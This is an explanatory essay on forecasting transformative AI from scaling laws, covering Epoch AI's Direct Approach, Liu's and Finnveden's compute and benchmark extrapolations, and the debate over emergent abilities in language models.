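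Real judges learn less from each token than an ideal judge would. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this with a slowdown factor, which is 50 for a judge who needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. They proposed measuring this factor by revealing a text word by word to volunteers, who would say when they were 90 per cent sure of its origin and earn rewards for speed and good calibration. In place of such data, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a staff poll with a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290.

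The forecast also needs a task that would change the economy if AI could do it, and Epoch AI chose scientific research. A model qualifies if a judge can't distinguish its scientific writing from a scientist's over a long enough text. Epoch AI puts a typical paper at about 5,600 tokens, but its staff's estimate of the length required had a median of about 21,000 tokens and an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000.

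Scaling laws then convert these two numbers into compute. For a developer who divides compute well between model size and data, Liu reduces the Chinchilla formula to

reducible loss = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the number of training operations. With the median judge, the median length and 90 per cent confidence, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.0044 nats per token, which takes about 10³⁵ operations. Other values from the poll give very different results.

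| Length of text (tokens) | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 53 times slower | 290 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10³³ operations | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 21,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 222,000 | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴² | 10³⁷ |

Because the exponent is small, fooling a judge for ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute. Uncertainty about the judge and the length is enough by itself to spread the middle 80 per cent of the distribution over about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI with the brain, for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

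Barnett favoured a narrower range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations, with 10⁴⁰ as a hard upper bound. He based this on his judgment of how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50.

### From compute to dates

The first results gave a probability of about 12 per cent that there was already transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A commenter on Barnett's post thought this suggested that something was wrong. Barnett replied that the calculation had deliberately ignored history and that 12 per cent was not so bad given that. Epoch AI later lowered the probability that transformative AI would require about 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest training run at the time.

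Because the method gives an upper bound, the model also moves every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale, so 10³⁵ operations becomes about 10³². It then adds projections of hardware prices, algorithms and spending, with spending starting at $61 million for the largest training run of 2023. The version on Epoch AI's page gives a 57 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050, with a median of 2029.

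In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar tried other inputs, using predictions about spending and algorithms from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Convergence Analysis, a research group, changed the assumptions about the judge and the length of text in a later version of the model.

| Inputs | Median year |
|---|---|
| First release, May 2023 | 2036 |
| Same, with the tournament experts' inputs | 2052 |
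| Same, with inputs from forecasters with strong track records | 2065 |
| Version that Convergence Analysis used | 2033 |
| Same, with judges 5 to 100 times slower than ideal | 2039 |
| Same, with text ten times as long | 2057 |
| Same, with judges 2 to 5 times slower than ideal | 2076 |
| Version on Epoch AI's page | 2029 |

Tournament forecasters with strong track records put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75 per cent when asked directly, but the model gives 53 per cent when run with their own inputs.

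Epoch AI did not present the model's dates as its researchers' overall views either. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2043. Besiroglu's estimate was 2045 or later, according to the description of a 2025 podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Barnett wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but thought existing models were probably even worse and hoped the method could become a better foundation.

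### Liu's calculation

Liu used the same relation and concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT. Liu's standard was an AI scientist whose papers pass peer review, and Liu treated peer review as a kind of Turing test.

Liu based the slowdown factor on data from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time after roughly 30 to 50 tokens, or 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. For GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the formula gives 0.14 nats per token for an ideal judge. Dividing this by the players' rate gives a slowdown factor between 5 and 14, and Liu used 10. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4.

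With odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4 should last for

10 × ln 10 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 170 tokens

or about 150 words. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times as long, so it takes about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, or 4 × 10³⁴ operations. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, the new model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, about 200 years of the world's economic output. Even if humanity spent half its output on the project and the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, Liu calculated, it would take until 2133.

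Liu's compute requirement is close to the 10³⁵ operations implied by Epoch AI's median inputs. Liu assumes a better judge but a shorter text, which nearly cancel out. Their conclusions differ mainly because Liu holds the price of compute and the quality of algorithms fixed. At Epoch AI's estimated rates of progress, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, developers would close a 2-billion-fold gap in less than nine years, around 2032.

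The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a scaled-up GPT. Liu expected the first general AI to need better data, a better architecture or other additions, and Epoch AI counts such improvements as algorithmic progress in its model.

### How well the assumptions hold

The median threshold requires a model to come within 0.0044 nats of the entropy. *Chinchilla Scaling* estimates the irreducible loss with a standard error of 0.03, about seven times as large, so no measured loss could confirm that a model had passed the threshold. The refit's reducible loss of 0.16 also raises the judge's 19 tokens in the Chinchilla example to 29.

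The constant does not enter the compute calculation directly, but it affects the other parameters. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls it a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting the rest of the formula at the same time. Convergence Analysis put the refitted values into Epoch AI's original notebook, which uses somewhat different assumptions from the interactive model. The median compute fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

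A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the constant describes one architecture, training method and dataset, and need not be the entropy of text. Barnett agreed that it might not be, for example because models can read only a limited amount of context, but saw no problem in principle if the class of models was broad enough. The commenter also asked why loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are probably worse than any GPT at predicting tokens. Barnett answered that the approach depends on whether people can recognise a model's writing and has almost nothing to do with how well they predict text, so the results of Shlegeris and colleagues do not refute it.

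The slowdown factor causes a deeper problem, because it makes the forecast depend on the judge's skill. In the table of dates, better judges lead to later forecasts because they reject models that worse judges would pass. But a model's ability to do science can't depend on how observant its readers are. The argument that an indistinguishable model must be competent works for an ideal judge, who would catch any defect, but a judge who is 53 times slower may miss the errors that make a paper worthless.

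Sempere doubted the slowdown, since judges who knew they were too cautious could update faster, and suspected that people sometimes take evidence as support for the wrong conclusion. The calculation also assumes that confidence builds gradually. That would not hold for a model that writes convincingly almost all the time but occasionally makes a mistake that reveals it is a machine, like an image generator that draws strange hands.

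Producing output indistinguishable from a human's may be sufficient for a task, but it isn't necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can play superb Go in a style no person would use. They therefore call their result an upper bound on the compute required, though Sempere thought they should have made this clearer. No one knows how far the bound is from the true requirement, and Epoch AI's two-sevenths adjustment is a guess.

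It is also doubtful that imitating text is enough to do a scientist's job. The Chinchilla formula describes average loss over web pages, books, news and code. One commenter suggested that developers may already have used all the scientific papers they could get, in which case more text of other kinds could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science. Barnett had no scaling data for scientific text and hoped to update his model when someone produced it.

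Other commenters raised problems with using papers as the standard:

- Important papers go beyond earlier ones, so a model could imitate the existing literature without discovering anything. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 already wrote original poems, and that the aim was to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts.
- A short result can require a lot of thought. An equation may take up one line, so the length of a paper may understate the reasoning behind it.
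- Scientists have to run experiments, and a model can't check its ideas against the world by reading. Barnett agreed, and called the assumption that transformative AI would follow from good reasoning "questionable".

The last reply makes the threshold much less useful for a timeline. If the threshold marks only reliable reasoning over long texts, the forecaster still has to estimate how soon such reasoning would change the economy.

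### The forecasts in 2026

According to the Chinchilla formula, a model trained with the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would have a reducible loss of 0.083 nats per token. It could pass as human for about 1,100 tokens with Epoch AI's median judge, or 280 with Liu's. If algorithmic progress tripled effective compute every year for three years, these figures would rise to only about 1,900 and 460.

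Yet by late 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks usually involve far more text than that. This fits Barnett and Besiroglu's warning that their estimate was an upper bound. Developers were no longer relying on imitation alone, and reinforcement learning doesn't require a model's work to look human. Liu had expected text prediction to need additions of some kind.

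It is too early to judge the forecast dates. AI had not changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by December 2026, but Epoch AI's model put the chance of such a change by 2025 at only 10 per cent, and its median date is still three years away.

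## Projecting benchmark scores from loss in 2020

More than two years before the Direct Approach derived the relationship between loss and ability from theory, Lukas Finnveden tried to measure it. OpenAI had tested the eight GPT-3 models on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published in December 2020, used these scores to estimate how much compute a model would need to do nearly as well as possible on the benchmarks. It was the most developed attempt of its time to connect the scaling laws with what models can do. Finnveden also asked what work such a model could take over, but the scores were much less useful for answering that question.

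### Putting eleven kinds of test on one scale

Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic. In WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, a model reads that Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and has to identify who "he" is. The scores were "few-shot", meaning that the model's input included some worked examples but the model had no training on the task.

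Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. Guessing gets half the questions right in WinoGrande and almost none in five-digit addition. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score:

normalised score = (score − chance) ÷ (maximum − chance)

Finnveden partly guessed the maximum score, setting it about 5 per cent above the human score where one existed. Translation had no good figure, so the choice there was somewhat arbitrary. On WinoGrande, GPT-3 scored 77.7 per cent and people score 94. With chance at 50 and the maximum at 99, GPT-3's normalised score is 57 per cent.

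The overall average gives each category equal weight. OpenAI's own average, taken over individual benchmarks, rises sharply at the largest model, mainly because ten of the benchmarks are arithmetic tests, and scores on those jumped at that size. Weighting categories equally makes the rise much gentler. It also gives one set of SAT analogy questions as much weight as SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests.

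### Why the scores are plotted against loss

Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against loss rather than model size, because loss reflects both size and training data. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the 2020 recipe was far more than the small ones needed and only just enough for GPT-3. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size. A trend based on size would have been too flat, and would have underestimated how much a larger model gains when its training text grows as well.

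Projecting benchmark scores from loss only works if loss is a good proxy for benchmark performance. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little would have to do equally well whenever their losses were equal. Finnveden was willing to assume this and expected deviations on individual benchmarks to average out. The GPT-3 data could not confirm the assumption, because the eight models differed in size but were trained on the same amount of text. The method doesn't require all tasks to improve at the same rate.

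The loss axis is logarithmic. Loss follows power laws in parameters, data and compute, so a trend that is straight on this axis is also straight against the logarithm of compute.

Finnveden fitted two kinds of curve to the scores:

- Straight lines, which were likely to be too optimistic above 90 per cent, because progress usually slows near the maximum.
- S-shaped curves, which run from 0 to 100 per cent and are steepest at 50. Finnveden thought these were the better central guess, but more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because the scores showed little sign of bending yet.

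It is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend without many measurements from beyond the bend, and Finnveden had few.

The last step converts loss into compute. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law was going to conflict with their data law at around 10¹² parameters, so Finnveden used their joint formula for N parameters and D tokens instead:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

For any given loss, some choice of N and D minimizes the number of operations, 6ND, needed to reach it. With N and D chosen this way, the loss falls roughly as C^−0.044, a little more slowly than under the compute law. Finnveden noted that another set of constants from the same paper would make the compute estimates two to five times larger.

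### What the curves showed

Most categories started and ended at similar levels and improved at similar rates. Finnveden found this surprising for such different tasks, though it happens partly because researchers choose benchmarks of suitable difficulty for current models.

Arithmetic, word scrambling and adversarial inference did not follow the pattern. Scores on arithmetic and word scrambling, in which a model has to put the letters of a word back in order, stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose quickly. Finnveden attributed this to the tasks being narrow and becoming easy once a model has learned the trick. The adversarial inference benchmark, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage. Its creators paid people to write questions that would fool a model, trained a new model on those questions, and repeated the process. On the hardest round,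 all the smaller GPT-3 models scored about 33 per cent, no better than guessing, and only the largest began to improve.

The full-sized GPT-3 otherwise followed the trend from the smaller models. Finnveden concluded that scaling alone was less likely to bring a big surprise across a wide range of tasks, and that the trend was less likely to stop suddenly.

Near-optimal scores looked at least three orders of magnitude of compute away. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought a ten-thousandfold increase might be. An increase of five to six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. Applying the joint formula to these estimates gives the following figures.

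| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Approximate cost at 2020 prices | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | $1 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.23 |
| 100,000 times | $100 billion | 130 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.00 |
| 1 million times | $1 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion | 0.91 |

The last two losses are lower than even the 2026 estimate of the entropy of web text, so it may be impossible for any model to reach them. Finnveden had considered that the loss might level off, and expected scores to keep rising with compute if it did, because scores probably had a steadier relationship with the reducible loss. If so, the forecast could still hold, but the total loss, which Finnveden had compared scores with, was the wrong quantity to extrapolate.

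Finnveden lowered the central estimate of the cost of reaching the target by about an order of magnitude, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. This allowed for better algorithms, which would reduce the cost, and a shortage of data, which could increase it. Cheaper hardware might reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

Common Crawl contained only a little over a trillion tokens by Finnveden's count, far less than the table requires. The rest of the web might hold 10 to 100 times as much, mostly of lower quality. Google had scanned books containing about 4 trillion words, and developers could also use video or private email. Finnveden thought developers could get at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl contained, and that using poorer sources beyond that might make training up to ten times as expensive.

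A model of this size would also be expensive to run. At GPT-3's price of one cent for 250 tokens, and with cost proportional to size, a model with about 30 trillion parameters would cost one cent per word, about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute. The 130-trillion-parameter model in the table would cost about four cents per word, so Finnveden was also counting on running costs falling at least tenfold.

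### From high scores to paid work

Using the scores to forecast when AI might change the economy required a second conversion, from benchmark performance to the ability to do jobs. Finnveden had no data for this and relied on judgment.

A high benchmark score is hard to interpret because a model may not solve a problem the way a person would. Benchmarks often contain statistical patterns that give away the answers. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes how researchers responded after BERT outscored people on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. For HellaSwag, they generated wrong answers that seem plausible to a model but absurd to a person. For WinoGrande, they used an algorithm to remove giveaway patterns from 44,000 questions. Finnveden pointed out that this kind of filtering keeps benchmarks difficult but makes their relation to useful work less clear.

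Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a model that reached human level on one of these benchmarks after training on thousands of its questions, but would have been much more impressed by a single model that did so on nearly all of them with at most 100 examples of each. The second model would have less opportunity to learn the quirks of each test, and could probably do many other tasks from a few examples too.

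Finnveden expected that developers could quite easily adapt such a model to automate three kinds of work:

- **Customer service and telemarketing**, where each exchange is short but customers phrase their requests in many different ways.
- **Personal assistance**, such as scheduling, booking restaurants and medical appointments, routine emails and shopping.
- **Research assistance**, such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers, and writing or checking routine code.

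The list of tasks came from the draft report containing Ajeya Cotra's brain-based forecast. Some benchmarks clearly relate to these tasks because they test whether a model can resolve ambiguous wording or find information in a text. None of the benchmarks tests coding, so Finnveden assumed that coding ability would improve along with the other skills. Companies might still need years to put the systems to use.

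Even perfect scores would have given little direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans, understand particular people deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. The benchmarks consist of short questions that people find easy, so they can't measure ability above human level. Finnveden's best guess was that a model that mastered them would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, and probably could not automate most economic activity.

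A language-technology researcher who commented on the post was more sceptical. A model trained on the tasks had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE without transforming the economy. Human scores on such benchmarks can also be low because the questions are ambiguous and people disagree about the answers. Once a model matches those scores, the benchmark can no longer show whether the model handles difficult cases as carefully as a person would.

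The two also disagreed about how reliable a high-scoring model would be. Finnveden guessed that a model scoring 90 per cent on these difficult questions would be right at least 99 per cent of the time in ordinary use, which would be good enough for many purposes. With an error rate of 0.1 to 1 per cent, someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong item about once a year. The researcher replied that models with high scores on an earlier inference benchmark had failed within five minutes of casual use.

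Most jobs also involve tasks that are hard to turn into questions and answers. A journalist has to decide what is newsworthy, find sources and judge whether to trust them. Customer service staff work with confusing company computer systems, and an automated agent would need access to every action the staff can take. Building that access is a large part of automating the job, and once a company has done it, customers might be just as happy with a web page.

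Finnveden agreed that a model with a million times GPT-3's compute would not do a journalist's or a manager's job as well as a person, and that automating routine tasks would not transform the economy. But learning that a model would master dozens of benchmarks in 2022 instead of 2032 should still change anyone's view of how fast AI was progressing.

The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer wanted someone to break jobs down into the benchmark scores they would require. The reviewer also thought automation might come suddenly, since many jobs need a mix of skills that only a fairly general system would have. In that case, employment could change suddenly after scores had risen smoothly.

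### Adding PaLM and GPT-4

Finnveden checked the projections twice. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added Google's PaLM, and *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023) added two newer models. Relative to the trend, PaLM-2 performed much like PaLM. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, so each of its results in the table is for a single test.

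| Model | Better than projected | About as projected | Worse than projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading comprehension | Sentence completion, pronoun questions, factual questions |
| GPT-4 | ARC (school science questions) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

PaLM also made large gains on ANLI, where the smaller GPT-3 models had scored around chance. The average was almost exactly on trend in both updates. Finnveden didn't give this much weight, because the average combines categories in an arbitrary way. The result was also slightly disappointing, since the projection didn't include algorithmic improvements that should have helped PaLM and GPT-4. Allowing for these, Finnveden thought both models were probably a little below the trend.

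The average was a better guide than any single category, and later work on larger sets of tasks found the same. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports that overall scores on two harder collections, BIG-bench and MMLU, follow a fairly smooth S-curve over five orders of magnitude of compute.

### Losses that could not be compared

Neither update could test whether loss predicts scores, because both used losses estimated from compute and data rather than measured ones. Google did not report a loss for PaLM, so Finnveden estimated its position on the graph from its parameters and training tokens. For PaLM-2, these numbers came from a press leak (340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens). For GPT-4, Finnveden had only Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

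Chinchilla complicated the conversion further. In the comments on the 2022 update, one reader overlaid DeepMind's graphs and concluded that 10²⁵ operations could now achieve what would have taken 10²⁷ with the old training method. Finnveden replied that the saving would be smaller because the original projection had already assumed faster growth in data beyond the crossing. Finnveden tried to calculate the saving, but the two papers used different text and tokenizers, so their losses couldn't be compared. Finnveden had also compared DeepMind's constant of 1.69 with Branwen's figure of 0.7, until Branwen pointed out that the units differed.

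For the 2023 update, Finnveden used the 2020 formula to estimate the parameters and tokens needed to reach each GPT-3 model's loss, then used the Chinchilla formula to convert these into a reducible loss. This assumes that the OpenAI and DeepMind teams were about equally good at training models of the shape the 2020 recipe recommended.

With curves fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM, the average had previously been projected to reach 90 per cent at about 10²⁸ operations. The new conversion lowered that to about 5 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much, with the same test scores. Finnveden put 90 per cent about one order of magnitude away and 95 per cent about three. But the Chinchilla result raised the compute estimate in Cotra's brain-based forecast, because a model of a given size now needed more text.

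### Benchmarks and work in 2026

By 2022 Finnveden considered the original benchmarks almost solved and recommended harder ones such as MMLU. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), leading models now routinely score above 90 per cent on MMLU, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

The compute estimate seems to have been about right. Grok 4's 2025 training run used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's, which matches Finnveden's revised estimate for 90 per cent. Five years of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate would make that equivalent to nearly 400,000 times GPT-3's compute, which is within the range of five to six orders of magnitude that Finnveden thought would more likely than not be enough. The comparison is loose, because newer models also learn through reinforcement learning and may have seen some of the test questions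 during training.

Developers have since built products for much of the work on Finnveden's list. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra (2026) can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and research a topic online and draft a summary. In software, models can do far more than the routine coding Finnveden had in mind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research and development, and adds that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

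Whole jobs have proved harder, as both Finnveden and the sceptical commenter expected. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards applied to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models still did not meet the standard for an employee.

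Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than economic impact. Researchers often design benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools, which the short benchmark questions of 2020 did not involve.

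Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to valuable work, and scores on them can start very low. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12 per cent.

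## Why an average loss does not say which abilities appear

Finnveden's projections were more accurate for the average of many benchmarks than for any single one. The loss is also an average, over every token in a large body of text. A model can gain an ability without visibly changing this average, which can also fall when the model has gained no ability that matters to a forecaster.

Kaplan and colleagues warned of this when they compared falling loss to economic growth. An economy may grow by 2 per cent both in a year when factories switch to electric motors and in a year when they don't, and nobody could tell from the totals which year was which. Kaplan and colleagues also quoted the phrase "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

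### A skill that matters for one token in 10,000

Suppose a skill matters for one token in every 10,000, such as the token that follows the equals sign in a sum. A model without the skill has a loss of 5 nats on those tokens, which means it typically gives the right one a probability of 0.7 per cent. A model with the skill has a loss of 0.5 nats and gives the right token about 61 per cent. The second model usually succeeds where the first almost always fails, but its average loss is lower by only

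(5 − 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00045 nats per token

On GPT-3's curve, about half a per cent more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. That change is too small to detect from the published fits. The two compute laws of 2020 give values for GPT-3's loss that differ by 0.03 nats, nearly seventy times as much.

Ten times GPT-3's compute lowers the loss by 0.18 nats, as much as learning 400 skills of this kind would. But a model could also get the same reduction by learning other things and none of these skills. The scaling law gives the total reduction but not how it divides among the things a model could learn.

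In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. Any reader would notice if "she" became "he". A model that chooses between the two pronouns at random has a loss of one bit on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, and Branwen puts the difference between random and perfect choice at less than 0.02. The effect on a whole text is smaller, because many sentences contain no such choice. Branwen estimates that rarer mistakes, such as forgetting that a character is dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

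The arithmetic shows that an important skill can have a tiny effect on the loss. It does not establish Branwen's conclusion that the last bits matter most, because many unimportant regularities, such as how a particular website formats its dates, also have tiny effects.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares predicting a model's performance on one task to predicting the weather on a given day, which is harder than predicting it for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text barely moves. Several of the researchers, then at Anthropic, had helped write the 2020 scaling papers at OpenAI.

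A result in one of those papers fits the comparison less well. Henighan and colleagues tracked the loss on 1,000 separate images as their models grew. The loss on essentially every image fell along a smooth curve, and a quick check of individual text passages showed the same pattern. The loss on a single example was therefore much steadier than the weather on a single day. But each image is 3,072 tokens long, so its loss is also an average, and an abrupt change in a handful of tokens would barely affect it.

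### An answer that has to be entirely right

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of getting all n tokens right is

pⁿ = e^(−n × loss per answer token)

A modest fall in the loss on the answer can therefore produce a large rise in the score.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on those tokens (nats) | Ten-token answer fully right | Fifty-token answer fully right |
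|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | almost never |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 61% |

When accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the score on ten-token answers rises from 11 to 60 per cent. But even at 95 per cent, the model gets more than nine in ten fifty-token answers wrong. Someone who tested only the longer answers would see almost no progress until the model had nearly mastered the shorter ones.

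Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misinterprets a question gets most of the answer wrong, while a model that makes an early mistake may recover from it. Both effects would change the numbers in the table, but the score would still rise more steeply for long answers than for short ones.

### Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family

In 2020, arithmetic was the clearest case of a sudden rise. Brown and colleagues gave each of the eight GPT-3 models 2,000 random problems of each type and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows the percentage of two-digit addition problems that five of the models solved with different numbers of worked examples in the input.

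| Parameters | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

With fifty examples in the prompt, the score on two-digit addition rises from 12 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model to 56 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model took about twice the compute to train, which lowers the loss by about 3 per cent under GPT-3's compute law. Three-digit addition required a larger model still. According to Ganguli and colleagues, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of these problems right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the full GPT-3 got 80 per cent.

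A model's score also depends on more than its loss. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 15, 73 or 56 per cent of the two-digit additions depending on the examples it was given, although its average loss on web text was the same throughout.

Memorised answers do not explain GPT-3's success at three-digit arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes typical of someone doing the calculation, such as failing to carry a 1.

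Strict scoring, which counts an answer only if every digit is right, explains some of the jump. If we treat each three-digit sum as three independent digits, a model that scores 8 per cent gets 43 per cent of its digits right, and one that scores 80 per cent gets 93 per cent right. Models that scored below 1 per cent would be getting fewer than 22 per cent of their digits right, while random guessing would get 10 per cent. A test with partial credit would have shown progress earlier, but the rise at the end would still have been steep.

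The length of the answer doesn't fully explain GPT-3's scores, either. If it had got each digit right 93 per cent of the time, it would have solved about three-quarters of four-digit additions. It solved about a quarter of them, and 9 or 10 per cent of five-digit problems, which implies an accuracy of about 71 and 62 per cent per digit. Accuracy per digit fell as the sums got longer, and a forecaster could not have calculated that drop from the scores on shorter sums.

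The jump is also less sudden than it looks on a graph. OpenAI trained no model between the ones with 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger took more than thirteen times as much compute to train. If developers' largest training runs grew fourfold a year, an increase of that size would take nearly two years.

Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes for 6 times 4 and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with high probability. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased.

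Models of different sizes showed similar stages when asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave neither correct answer much probability. Larger ones named a president but answered "George Washington" both times, and only the largest got both right. This suggests that the loss on an answer can fall smoothly while the kind of mistake changes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

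In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

Their examples go well beyond arithmetic:

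- **Exam questions.** On MMLU, models of the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families did no better than guessing up to about 10²² training operations, and far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.
- **Word meanings.** The Word in Context test asks whether a word, such as "outfitter", has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given one example. PaLM succeeded at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.
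- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only from about 10²³ operations.

The scale at which an ability appears varies between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, even though PaLM used slightly less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that one reason might be PaLM's training text, which had more computer code and more languages. A forecaster who knew the threshold for one model family could therefore be wrong about the threshold for another.

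Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument that sharp rises come from measures such as exact-match accuracy, which give no credit for answers that are nearly right. With smoother measures, such as the probability of the right tokens, the same models improve gradually and predictably as they grow.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They agreed that exact matching can make a series of small improvements look like a leap. On six emergent tasks from the BIG-bench collection, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought exact matching was an incomplete explanation, because many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so the model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake.

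But multiple-choice scores can hide progress too. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 20 to 35 per cent while a wrong option stays at 40, its answer is still wrong and its score does not change. Wei and colleagues' objection therefore rules out answer length as a general explanation, but not the choice of measure.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some abrupt changes in performance remain even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss on training text instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when a continuous measure was used.

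Henighan and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020. They trained models on computer-generated mathematics problems and tested them on problems harder than any in the training data. Models of different sizes did almost equally well if they had the same training loss. So Finnveden's decision to plot scores against loss was reasonable, at least for models trained on the same material.

Du and colleagues' thresholds come closest in this research to the threshold loss that the 2020 forecasters needed. But a threshold's value in nats depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Researchers also locate a threshold by training models that pass it, so they cannot find one this way for an ability that no model has yet shown.

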